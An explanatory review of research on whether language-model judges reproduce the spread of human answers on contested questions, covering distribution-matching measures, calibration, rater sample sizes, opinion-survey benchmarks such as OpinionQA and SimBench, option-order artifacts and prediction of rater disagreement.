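# Whether Language-Model Judges Reproduce the Spread of Human Opinion on Contested Questions

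## Contested questions, language-model judges and how a match is measured

Informed people disagree on some questions, such as whether a comment is offensive or which of two chatbot replies is better, and no answer key can settle them. Technology companies and researchers have long paid panels of people to answer such questions. Increasingly, they use a language model instead, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They use its answers to grade and train other programs. A panel of people usually gives a spread of answers. For several years, researchers have been measuring whether language models produce the same spread, and they often find a narrower one.

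Eight people rated how offensive a Reddit comment was on a five-point scale from A ("not offensive at all") to E ("very offensive"). The commenter swore, hoped that the courts would strike down certain laws, and wanted old, falsely pious men to stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Two people chose A, two chose B, three chose C, nobody chose D and one chose E. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) gave the same comment to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. The model assigned 52% to D, which nobody had chosen, and 40% to C. It assigned 7% to A and B combined, although half the people had chosen one of them.

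To reproduce the split, the model would have needed to put roughly a quarter of its probability on A, a quarter on B, a little over a third on C and an eighth on E. This requirement concerns only frequencies, so the model does not have to work out who among the eight was right. Users do not always want such a match. For example, the operators of a website with its own written rule on offensive language want that rule applied, whatever the public thinks. But anyone who uses a model in place of a panel assumes that it meets some version of this requirement.

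A contested question is one that informed people answer differently and that no answer key settles. A judge is a language model that rates, labels or compares texts in place of a human rater. The human answer distribution is the share of people in a stated population who choose each option. Researchers get the judge's distribution from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, from asking it the question repeatedly, or from percentages it writes out. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* against treating the three methods as interchangeable.

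A language-model judge can be a base model or a post-trained model. A base model has been trained only to predict text. A post-trained model is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and produce answers people prefer. All the familiar chatbots are post-trained. Much of that further training uses preference labels, records of which of two responses a rater considered better. In an example from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One reply works through a list of considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it comes down to personal preference. Raters disagreed about which was better, as one might expect, since some people want the list and some do not. Developers use such labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses,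 and then use its scores to train the chatbot. If a judge supplies the labels, the way it handles disagreement affects the chatbot's training too.

### Mistakes, disagreement and doubt

Some of the eight Reddit raters may not have been paying attention. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, use "annotation error" only for labels that a rater gives for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness, a misread instruction or an interface fault. Better training and clearer guidelines reduce these errors. They will not and should not eliminate legitimate variation, which arises when the task is ambiguous or people's values differ.

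Genuine disagreement and rater error are harder to tell apart in real data than to define. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They then excluded 19 raters for poor work, for instance because they had finished suspiciously fast or had given every conversation the same label. Plenty of disagreement remained. But a speed check cannot catch a diligent rater who misunderstood the question, and Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere belief from noise needs more work. *VariErr NLI* (2024) collects a written explanation with every label so that a checker can judge whether the reason makes sense. If it does, the label counts as variation, however unusual it looks.

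Rater error may explain part of the spread. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of split preference labels from two datasets by cause. Errors in the responses, which some raters may have missed or given little weight, figured in 14% of the cases from one dataset and 24% from the other. One difference of taste, over how long a response should be, figured in 38% and 44%. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Ratings diverged most on prompts of middling to high harm, such as a request for the objects that the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and people with more education gave lower ones. Random carelessness would not line up with people's backgrounds in this way. But the traits explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings,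 and about 7% once the analysis let them interact, so they show that some of the disagreement is systematic but not that most of it is.

A model's doubt about a fact is different from disagreement among people. If asked in which of two years a treaty took effect, a model may put 60% on one and 40% on the other. Only one year is right, so the split reflects missing knowledge, and a better model would put nearly everything on the correct year. On a contested question, the same split could mean that the model has failed to settle on an answer, or it could reflect a 60/40 split among people. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that a widely spread prediction may reflect genuine disagreement or unsupported uncertainty, and only a comparison with real human answers can show which. Similarly, a judge that puts 97% on one answer has made no error if 97% of people give that answer.

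### Measures of a match

Studies measure how closely a judge's distribution of answers matches people's in several ways, and an invented example shows how the measures work. Suppose a large population rates a comment on a four-point scale from "not offensive" to "very offensive", and its answers split 40/30/20/10 percent from mildest to harshest. A judge gives 90/8/2/0. Let P be the people's shares, Q the judge's, and N the number of options, here four. A uniform guess, which gives each option 25% whatever the comment says, serves as a benchmark.

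Total variation distance adds up the gaps between the two sets of shares and halves the sum:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|, summed over the options k.

The gaps for the judge are 0.50, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.10, which makes a distance of 0.50, meaning that half of its probability is on the wrong options. The gaps for the uniform guess are 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, which makes a distance of 0.20. So the judge picks the most common human answer but is still further from the human answers than a guess made without reading the comment. These numbers are invented, but the pattern also appears on the Reddit comment, where the distance is about 0.55 for the Llama model and 0.28 for a uniform guess. That comment had only eight raters, which is too few to rely on.

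Total variation ignores the order of the options. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), the source of the widely used OpinionQA survey questions, gives the example of a question that everyone answers with "a great deal". If one model answers "a fair amount" and another answers "not at all", total variation rates both as complete failures, though the first is nearly right. Total variation can also be small when a judge misses a minority view entirely. On the invented item, a judge that answered 40/30/30/0 would have a distance of only 0.10, yet it would give no probability to an answer that one person in ten holds. Wu and Bodhwani recommend a separate check for this failure.

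Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, deals with the order. It asks how much probability someone would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and how many steps along the scale each portion must travel. On an ordered scale with equal steps there is a short formula:

WD(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, summed over k = 1 to N − 1,

where F(k) is the share on option k or any option before it. For the people these running totals are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, and for the judge 0.90, 0.98 and 1.00. The differences sum to 0.88. For the uniform guess they sum to 0.50. The largest possible value is N − 1, which occurs when everyone is at one end and the judge is at the other, so Santurkar and colleagues turn the distance into an alignment score between 0 and 1 and average it over questions:

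alignment = 1 − WD(P, Q) / (N − 1).

The judge gets 0.71 and the uniform guess 0.83.

A score of 0.71 is less impressive than it sounds, because no answer on this item can score below 0.33. People's answers are spread along the scale, so no answer can be far from all of them. A judge that put everything on the second option would score 0.73, higher than the judge that got the most common answer right, even though it would miss that answer and show no spread. Occhipinti and colleagues note a related distortion. When human answers are spread out, a spread-out prediction tends to score well even if it follows them no more closely. The formula also treats every step on the scale as equally long, but it is only a convention that the step from "slightly" to "fairly" equals the step from "fairly" to "very". Some answers do not fit on a scale. Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out and count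 them separately, and they place a final hedge such as "neither" at the average position of the other options.

Spread by itself has its own measure, normalized entropy:

H(P) / log N, where H(P) = −Σ P(k) log P(k).

Normalized entropy is 0 when all answers fall on one option and 1 when every option is equally common. In the example, it is 0.92 for the people and 0.27 for the judge. Occhipinti and colleagues found similar values in the models they tested on five-point rating tasks, with averages of 0.919 for base models and 0.274 for post-trained ones. Entropy doesn't depend on which options the answers fall on, so a judge that answered 10/20/30/40, the reverse of the people's distribution, would match their entropy exactly.

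The score in SimBench, a collection of 20 datasets by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, builds the comparison with a uniform guess into the number:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, uniform)).

A perfect match scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and the judge in the example scores −150. Because the score divides by the distance between the human answers and a uniform distribution, small errors produce large penalties when people split almost evenly, and the score is undefined when they split exactly evenly. The reported scores therefore divide by the average distance to uniform over the whole dataset. If that average were 0.40, the judge would score −25 on this item and the uniform guess would score +50. A uniform guess then scores 0 only on average over the dataset, so a score of 0 on a single question does not necessarily mean that the judge did as well as a uniform guess.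 The score is a rescaled total variation distance, so it also ignores the order of the options.

Variance correlation measures how well a judge predicts which items people will disagree about. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for yes-or-no labels. If a share p of people say yes, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p), which is highest at an even split and zero when everyone agrees. The measure is the Pearson correlation, over many items, between the people's variance and the variance implied by the judge's predicted shares. It cannot assess a single item. A judge that understates every disagreement can still score well if its variances rise and fall with the people's. Ni and colleagues give the example of two items on which 40% and 50% of people say yes while the model predicts 10% and 20%, which produces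 a perfect correlation. And since 20% yes and 80% yes have the same variance, a judge that swaps the yes and no shares gets the same score as one that predicts them correctly. The measure can, however, detect a judge that is roughly right on average but predicts disagreement on the wrong items, which a plain distance can miss.

The simplest test is whether the judge's top answer is also the most common human answer, and the judge passes it. Occhipinti and colleagues use this test as a cross-check because flattening or sharpening a prediction does not change its top answer. However, the test cannot distinguish a population that splits 40/30/20/10 from one that splits 97/1/1/1 if both have the same top answer.

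The table compares the judge's answer and the uniform guess with two other answers to the item, the reversed answer and one that puts everything on the second option.

| Measure (people: 40/30/20/10) | Judge 90/8/2/0 | Uniform 25/25/25/25 | Reversed 10/20/30/40 | Second option only 0/100/0/0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Wasserstein distance (lower is better) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
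| Alignment score (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Normalized entropy (people: 0.92) | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| SimBench score, single-item formula | −150 | 0 | −100 | −250 |
| Names the most common answer | yes | no top answer | no | no |

The reversed answer scores better than the judge on total variation but worse on alignment, and only the judge passes the last test. A researcher who reports a single row therefore chooses, in effect, which of the two looks better. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) finds that such choices also matter outside toy examples: when items can have several "correct" ratings, how researchers collect, combine and compare the ratings affects which judge ranks highest, and therefore what they conclude about the systems it grades.

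### Why calibration is the wrong test

An older way to check a model's probabilities in machine learning is to measure its calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Contested questions have no answer key, so researchers have counted the most common human answer as correct.

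That substitution fails badly on contested questions. Suppose the judge from the example puts 90% on its top answer for each of a hundred comments like the invented one, and its top answer matches people's most common answer on ninety of them. Its calibration is perfect. Yet on each of those ninety it gives 90/8/2/0 where people give 40/30/20/10, so the answers chosen by 60% of people get only 10% of its probability. Now suppose another judge reports exactly 40/30/20/10 every time. Its top answer always matches, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is 40%. Its calibration error is therefore 0.60, even though it reproduces the spread of people's answers exactly.

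In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed the same thing on real data. They used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. An oracle that looked up the human shares had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that they trained for the task, had an error of 0.14, so it looked better calibrated than the human shares themselves.

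They then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by one constant and so flattens all its predictions. Calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, which is nearly perfect, but the average total variation distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The flattening improved some of the worst predictions and worsened some that had been almost exact, because the same constant was applied to sentences that divide people and sentences that don't. RoBERTa is a very old model, but the oracle's bad score follows from arithmetic and would be as bad with any model in the comparison.

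### How many people, and which

The human shares are usually estimated from a handful of people, although the discussion so far has treated them as known. Aroyo and colleagues put the normal number of raters at three to five per item, and Occhipinti and colleagues used an average of about six ratings per text.

Five raters give a poor estimate of a population that splits 40/30/20/10. In 59% of such panels, nobody picks the harshest rating, even though a tenth of the population would. The population's most common answer is the sole leader in only about 38% of panels, and another answer beats it in about 39%. A judge that gave the population's exact shares would have an average total variation distance of 0.29 from the panel, which is worse than the 0.20 between a uniform guess and the population. This distance falls to 0.14 with 20 raters and about 0.07 with 100. Averaging over thousands of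 items makes the mean steadier but does not remove the inflation, because distances cannot be negative and so the sampling errors do not cancel out.

Entropy is biased in the opposite direction. Five-person panels drawn from this population have an average normalized entropy of 0.67, compared with a true value of 0.92, because small panels show less disagreement than the full population. A judge whose answers are concentrated therefore looks closer to the human spread than it is.

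The number of raters needed depends on the purpose. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that estimates of how polarized an item is improve quickly at first but gain little beyond 20 raters. Deciding which of two models is better seems to need more. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed total number of ratings, it can be better to collect fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds that raters have habits that carry over from one item to the next. When the analysis included those habits, the best number of raters for the DICES conversations rose from 40 to 100 on one error measure. A large enough dataset can also show what a good score would look like. Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each ChaosNLI item, treated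 them as a model's prediction and scored them against the full hundred. Two such draws had almost identical patterns of error, and RoBERTa's errors were far larger than those of either draw.

Adding raters from the same pool does not make the sample more representative of the wider population. Survey researchers weight responses to make up for groups that are hard to reach, and Santurkar and colleagues use those weights in the human shares they compare models with. Most rating datasets lack such weights. Some of the human distributions in SimBench come from American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the 100 raters of Li and colleagues were Americans on the recruitment site Prolific. Aroyo and colleagues also had trust-and-safety experts label their 350 conversations. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of them, nearly always because the expert labeled the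 conversation unsafe and the crowd labeled it safe. A judge that closely matched one of these groups would therefore not closely match the other.

Wu and Bodhwani note that the human shares also depend on the wording of the question, the order of the options and the date of collection. They also show that a model can match a whole population well while matching the groups within it badly. For example, one group might prefer option A by 80% to 20%, and another group of equal size might prefer option B by the same margin. If a model swaps the two groups' preferences, both the people and the model split evenly overall, so the total variation distance between them is zero, even though it is 0.60 within each group.

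## What opinion surveys show about language models' answers

The distribution of human answers is hard to estimate from a small panel. Opinion polls largely avoid this problem because pollsters put carefully worded multiple-choice questions to thousands of people and weight their answers. Much of the research on the spread of models' answers starts from polls because researchers can trust these human distributions, although answering a poll is a different task from grading a chatbot's replies.

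To test a model on a poll, the researcher shows it a question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:", then reads off the probability of each letter as the next thing the model would write. Suppose A to D get 0.30, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, an option for refusing gets 0.05, and the rest goes to words that are not options. Santurkar and colleagues set the refusal aside and rescale the other four to sum to 1, which gives about 50%, 33%, 13% and 3%. They compare this distribution with the weighted shares of the respondents to get an alignment score for each question, then average the scores over all questions. To see how well the model matches one group, such as Democrats or people over 65, they repeat the comparison with only that group's answers.

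The prompt in this test asks for the model's own answer, not a prediction of the public's answers, so a model that gives one firm answer has made no mistake about public opinion. Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset a probe and warn developers against optimizing for it indiscriminately. Some later tests ask the model to predict how a population would answer, which is closer to what people expect of a judge that replaces a panel.

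### The first two poll datasets

OpinionQA contains 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls and breaks down the answers by 60 US demographic groups. Santurkar and colleagues put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. These models are long obsolete, but the results shaped later research. Each of the 60 groups gave answers closer to those of the US public as a whole than any model did. Most of the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats differ from Republicans on climate change.

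Text-davinci-003, the most recent post-trained OpenAI model in the test, matched the public less well than davinci, an older base model. On most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and it gave President Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. To test whether the model had settled on some group's favorite answers, Santurkar and colleagues made a sharpened copy of each political group's answers, with nearly all the weight on the most common answer to each question. The model's answers resembled the sharpened copies for liberals and moderates. It left out the disagreements among Democrats, so a researcher who looked only at top answers would have wrongly concluded that it represented them very well.

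Base models' answers were closest to those of moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with lower incomes, while the answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Every model was poor at matching the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and frequent worshippers. Many of the differences between groups were small. For instance, the base model ada had an alignment score of 0.833 with people earning under $30,000 and 0.807 with people earning over $100,000.

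Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, applied the same approach to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international polls and 353 from the academic World Values Survey. They tested one post-trained model from Anthropic, where they worked. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When they asked the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, its answers were not closest to those of people who speak that language.

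Individual questions from GlobalOpinionQA show the concentration of the model's answers more plainly than the averages do. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model assigned a probability of 1.35% to the economy, which 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose. No country's answers to this question resemble the model's, so comparing it with a different population would not produce a match. On sex between unmarried adults, the model assigned 0.8% to "morally unacceptable", an answer that about 31% of Americans gave, and 67% to "depends on the situation".

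### SimBench

SimBench, a collection of 20 datasets by Hu and colleagues, directly tests whether a model can predict how a population answered. The prompt describes the population, such as American workers on Mechanical Turk. The datasets include OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, as well as gambles, moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires, joke ratings and factual quizzes, with participants from more than 130 countries. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 questions, each about a dataset's whole population. A second part has 6,343 questions about demographic groups, limited to topics on which the groups differ a lot. The overall score averages the two parts. Hu and colleagues read the letter probabilities of base models but had post-trained models write out percentages, because post-trained models scored better that way.

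SimBench tested 45 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 40.80 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed with 34.55, and DeepSeek-R1, the best model with downloadable weights, scored 34.52. A uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability, scores 0 on average, so the best model's distance from the human answers was about 59% of a uniform guess's distance. Most models scored below 20. Ten scored below zero, which is worse than a uniform guess. One of them, the post-trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, scored −21.36.

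Larger models did better. Within families such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count, so each doubling in size added a similar number of points. Longer reasoning before the answer made almost no difference:

| Model | Score with less reasoning | Score with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.55 | 33.11 |
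| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.89 | 33.16 |
| o4-mini | 27.77 | 28.99 |

Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step deliberation is too rational to reproduce human answers, because people often answer by rule of thumb. They did not test this explanation, and their study covered only four models.

The models at the top of the list all came out by mid-2025, so the scores do not cover the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may score higher, because they know more and SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam covering many subjects. The correlation with competition mathematics was only 0.48, so the large recent gains in mathematics may not carry over. Both correlations are imprecise because they come from only eight models.

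Models did best on ordinary survey questions about opinions and attitudes. They did worse at predicting choices between risky gambles and choices in the Moral Machine dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. They did worst on a Machiavellianism questionnaire, questions about conspiracy beliefs, and joke ratings, where even the five best models often did worse than a uniform guess.

Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training keeps models from simulating people with unwelcome traits and beliefs. This explanation is plausible for Machiavellians and conspiracy believers, but less so for people rating jokes. GPT-4.1 also scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, so safety training evidently does not block every unwelcome view. The joke ratings are the most worrying of these failures for language-model judges, because judging also involves scoring text on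 a scale.

### Recent surveys outside the West

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from five families of models with Pew surveys on religion in 12 Asian countries and territories. It measured agreement using the probabilities of the answer letters and the alignment score from OpinionQA. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored about 95% on questions that did not mention religion and 90% on those that did, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed nearly the same gap. The paper concludes that the models represent public opinion well in general but fail on religion.

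Their breakdown by topic casts doubt on that conclusion. GPT-4o mini scored lower on questions about demographics such as age and income (88.8%) than on questions about religion. For the small Llama 3.2 model in Taiwan, Shankar and colleagues report an alignment score of 0.95 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.88. That divergence also measures the gap between two distributions, and it is 1 when they do not overlap. On a scale of four or five options, answers that far from people's could not have an alignment score much above 0.8, so the two figures either cover different questions or are inconsistent.

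Asking a model questions in the local language can bring its answers closer to local opinion, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. In one study, asking Google's Gemma 3 about religion in Sinhala instead of English cut its divergence from Sri Lankan answers from 0.47 to 0.32. The Hellinger distance, a related measure, fell only from 0.49 to 0.47.

A model's country of origin does not reliably predict whose opinions it matches. Czolgowski and Iyasele (*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, 2026) had an American, a Polish and a Chinese model answer World Values Survey questions as people of a given country, sex, age and education. No model did best on its home country. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worst on Chinese respondents, and this was the worst result of any model on any country. Qwen3-4B was by far the smallest of the three, so its size may explain this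 result more than its origin does.

### Option order and flat answers

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives experimental support for a serious objection to many of these comparisons. The researchers asked 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey with answers from about 3.2 million people. The questions are about facts, such as a person's sex or whether she has given birth in the past year. People split almost evenly on the first question, and nearly all answer no to the second. The base models' answers were about equally spread out on both. Larger models gave more spread-out answers than smaller ones, whatever the question.

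This pattern made Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the models were responding to the layout of the options. They asked each question again with the options in many different orders, and every model favored the letter A, the smallest ones most strongly. A model that always picks A looks certain on any one ordering, but its answers are exactly uniform when averaged over all orderings, because each option is labeled A equally often. After this averaging, the base models' normalized entropy was close to 1 on every question. Post-trained models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to uniform than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

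Flat answers then distort comparisons between groups, because a model whose answers are nearly uniform will seem most aligned with whichever group is most evenly split, whatever that group believes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in the data behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. In the Pew polls, low-income, moderate, Protestant and Catholic respondents have the answers closest to uniform in their categories, and base models seemed to represent them best. People over 65 and the widowed have the answers furthest from uniform, and they seemed badly represented. The flatness of the models' answers is enough to explain this, without a theory about who writes the text on the internet. Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held up when they shuffled the options, but shuffling corrects only for the effect of the option letters. A model whose answers are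 still flat after shuffling will still match evenly split groups best.

The answer format can change which model looks closest to public opinion. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, put 158 questions about gender from OpinionQA to three small models in three formats. Mistral 7B was the closest of the three to the public in multiple choice and free text but the furthest when the models rated their agreement with statements. Gemma 3 12B showed the reverse pattern. In the rating format, each option becomes a statement, and the model's average agreement with the statements, rescaled to sum to 1, counts as its distribution. A model that half agreed with every statement would therefore get a uniform distribution. All three models looked closer to the public in this format, and Merzlyakova and colleagues attribute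 part of the improvement to this calculation.

The clearest recent example comes from Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*. They asked OLMo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter post-trained model, to write out percentages for World Values Survey questions without naming a country, and ranked 66 countries and regions by how well their real answers matched. The United States came first and Mongolia second, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text in training. Mongolians' answers are simply close to uniform, and so were the model's percentages. Liu and colleagues also report what a uniform guess would score for three of the countries, and from this one can work out how much of the distance between a uniform guess and a perfect match the model covers:

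| Country | OLMo 3.1's alignment score | Uniform guess | Share of the distance to a perfect score covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7% |

Two of the scores are almost equal, but the model captures far more of American opinion than of Mongolian opinion. The two other models with published figures, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, cover about half the distance for the United States and about a tenth for Mongolia. Mongolia was not near the top of either model's ranking to begin with, at 15th for Llama and 18th for Qwen.

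### Which findings hold up

The surveys do not support claims about which Americans the base models represent. Flat answers, which give every option equal probability, would produce the same ranking of groups, and the differences between groups were small to begin with. The evidence for the liberal lean of text-davinci-003 is stronger, although Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this lean too could be an artifact of how the models respond to option order. The model's answers are not flat, since it puts 99% of the probability on one option, and the lean remained when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options.

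The broad ranking of countries is more stable than its details. Liu and colleagues recomputed it for six models, including the 2026 model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, after mixing each model's written percentages with its letter probabilities. Mongolia fell by an average of 11 places, but the United States stayed at or near the top, and Myanmar, Egypt, Libya and Iraq stayed at the bottom. A separate test of everyday cultural knowledge gives some independent support. Across the 11 countries and regions where both tests were available, models tended to know more about the places whose opinions they matched better, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.80 for the written percentages. Eleven places are a small sample, but flat answers alone would not obviously produce this pattern.

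The complaint about flat answers largely doesn't apply to SimBench, which scores a uniform guess at zero, so a model cannot reach 40.80 by spreading its probability evenly. The low scores also agree with the census experiment, in which no model resembled the population. The critics and the people they criticize agree on the general point that the tested models match human answers poorly.

A model's answers can be concentrated each time it is asked and still be flatter than people's when averaged over different orderings of the options, as they were in the census results. Suppose a judge puts 95% on whichever of two options has the letter A. Its normalized entropy is 0.29 on any single ordering and 1 when averaged over both. Someone who uses that judge normally asks once, in one order, and gets the 95%. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of concentration in the letter probabilities of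 three post-trained models on the World Values Survey, where average normalized entropy was between 0.17 and 0.51, against 0.77 for people. These figures come straight from the models' probabilities, so they can't be the product of a scoring rule. However, some of that confidence may attach to a letter and have nothing to do with the question, and only changing the order of the options will show how much.

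### Answers in free text

Researchers can use free-text answers, which have no option letters, to check whether the narrowness comes from the multiple-choice format. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a US-representative sample of 1,208 people to rate how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their own views. The researchers then sorted the raters into opinion groups and calculated the share of groups whose ratings cleared a threshold. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, with DeepSeek-V3 scoring highest. A score of 1 would mean that every group felt represented.

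*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) also cites a moderate negative correlation between the score and political neutrality in the same experiment. Answers that take no side thus tend to leave more groups feeling unrepresented, perhaps because they state nobody's view forcefully.

A model can also cover every view without giving each its proper share. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, measured both on book reviews. They grouped the sentences of 1,000 human reviews of each book by meaning, then counted how many sentences from model-written reviews fell into each group. Some models covered nearly the full range of points that people made, but the rarer points still appeared less often than in human reviews. A panel of model judges with the same bias would occasionally give a minority opinion, but less often than people do.

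Models may also narrow their answers to suit the person asking. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits the answers of real crowds into claims and measures how many of those claims a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's beliefs.

Earlier work reported that post-trained models give less varied answers to open questions than base models do. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that much of this apparent loss of variety came from dropping irrelevant or unhelpful material and from combining several views into one longer answer. A reader who gets three opinions in one reply loses little if the next reply contains the same three. But a judge that must return a single letter or pick one of two responses cannot combine views this way, so any disagreement it leaves out is missing from the label.

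## How judges behave on items where human raters disagree

For a poll question about democracy and the economy, a model may have read decades of published arguments and poll results during training. A judge usually has to rate a text that nobody has written about, such as one Reddit comment or two replies to a user's request. Raters may disagree over details of that text, such as sarcasm or missing context. A model could therefore know how Americans divide on abortion and still fail to predict whether five people will agree that a particular tweet is offensive.

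A model that scores well on surveys may therefore not do well at judging. It might learn that raters split 70/30 on average across a large set of comments and predict that split for every comment. It would then match the overall spread without distinguishing the comments raters disagree about from the ones they agree on. There was an early sign of this problem in SimBench, where the best models did reasonably well on opinion surveys but often did worse than a uniform guess on joke ratings.

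### Predicting which texts divide raters

Ni and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether models can tell when human raters disagree. They used five datasets with binary labels. One labels hate speech on the social network Gab, three label whether a Reddit comment expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion (one for each), and the last records which of two chatbot replies raters found more helpful. From each dataset they drew 1,000 items at random, and also 200 items on which at least two raters opposed the majority and the minority made up between a third and a half of the panel.

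Ni and colleagues tested models of five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. At each size they paired an ordinary chat model with a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family that shares its base model. DeepSeek trained the largest R1 by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and trained the smaller ones to imitate it. The chat models answered once directly and once with a chain-of-thought prompt, which told them to reason in writing first. Ni and colleagues tested each model with and without five example items, and took its prediction either as a written percentage or from ten sampled answers. Three ways of reasoning, two kinds of prompt, two answer formats and five sizes make 60 setups. Every prompt included the raters' own guidelines and an instruction to consider why people might disagree.

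The percentages that models wrote predicted the human split far better than their sampled answers did, so the results here use the written percentages. The table gives the gap between the predicted and actual share of raters, averaged over the badly split items and the five model sizes, for prompts without examples. The last column shows results for a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on human labels.

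| Badly split items | Chat model, direct answer | Chat model, chain-of-thought | Reasoning model | Small trained model (ModernBERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preference | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.094 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.148 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.153 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 0.138 |

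Chain-of-thought helped the chat models in 70% of comparisons on these items. The reasoning models beat their chat counterparts in only 18%, and forcing them to reason for longer rarely made a significant difference. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's text focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model's text considered people with different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer could plausibly cause this difference.

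All the large models did worse on these items than a program that answered 50% every time. Since the minority share is never below a third, that program could not be off by more than 0.167 on any item, and it would be off by 0.10 on a three-to-two split. Every average error for the large models in the table is above 0.167.

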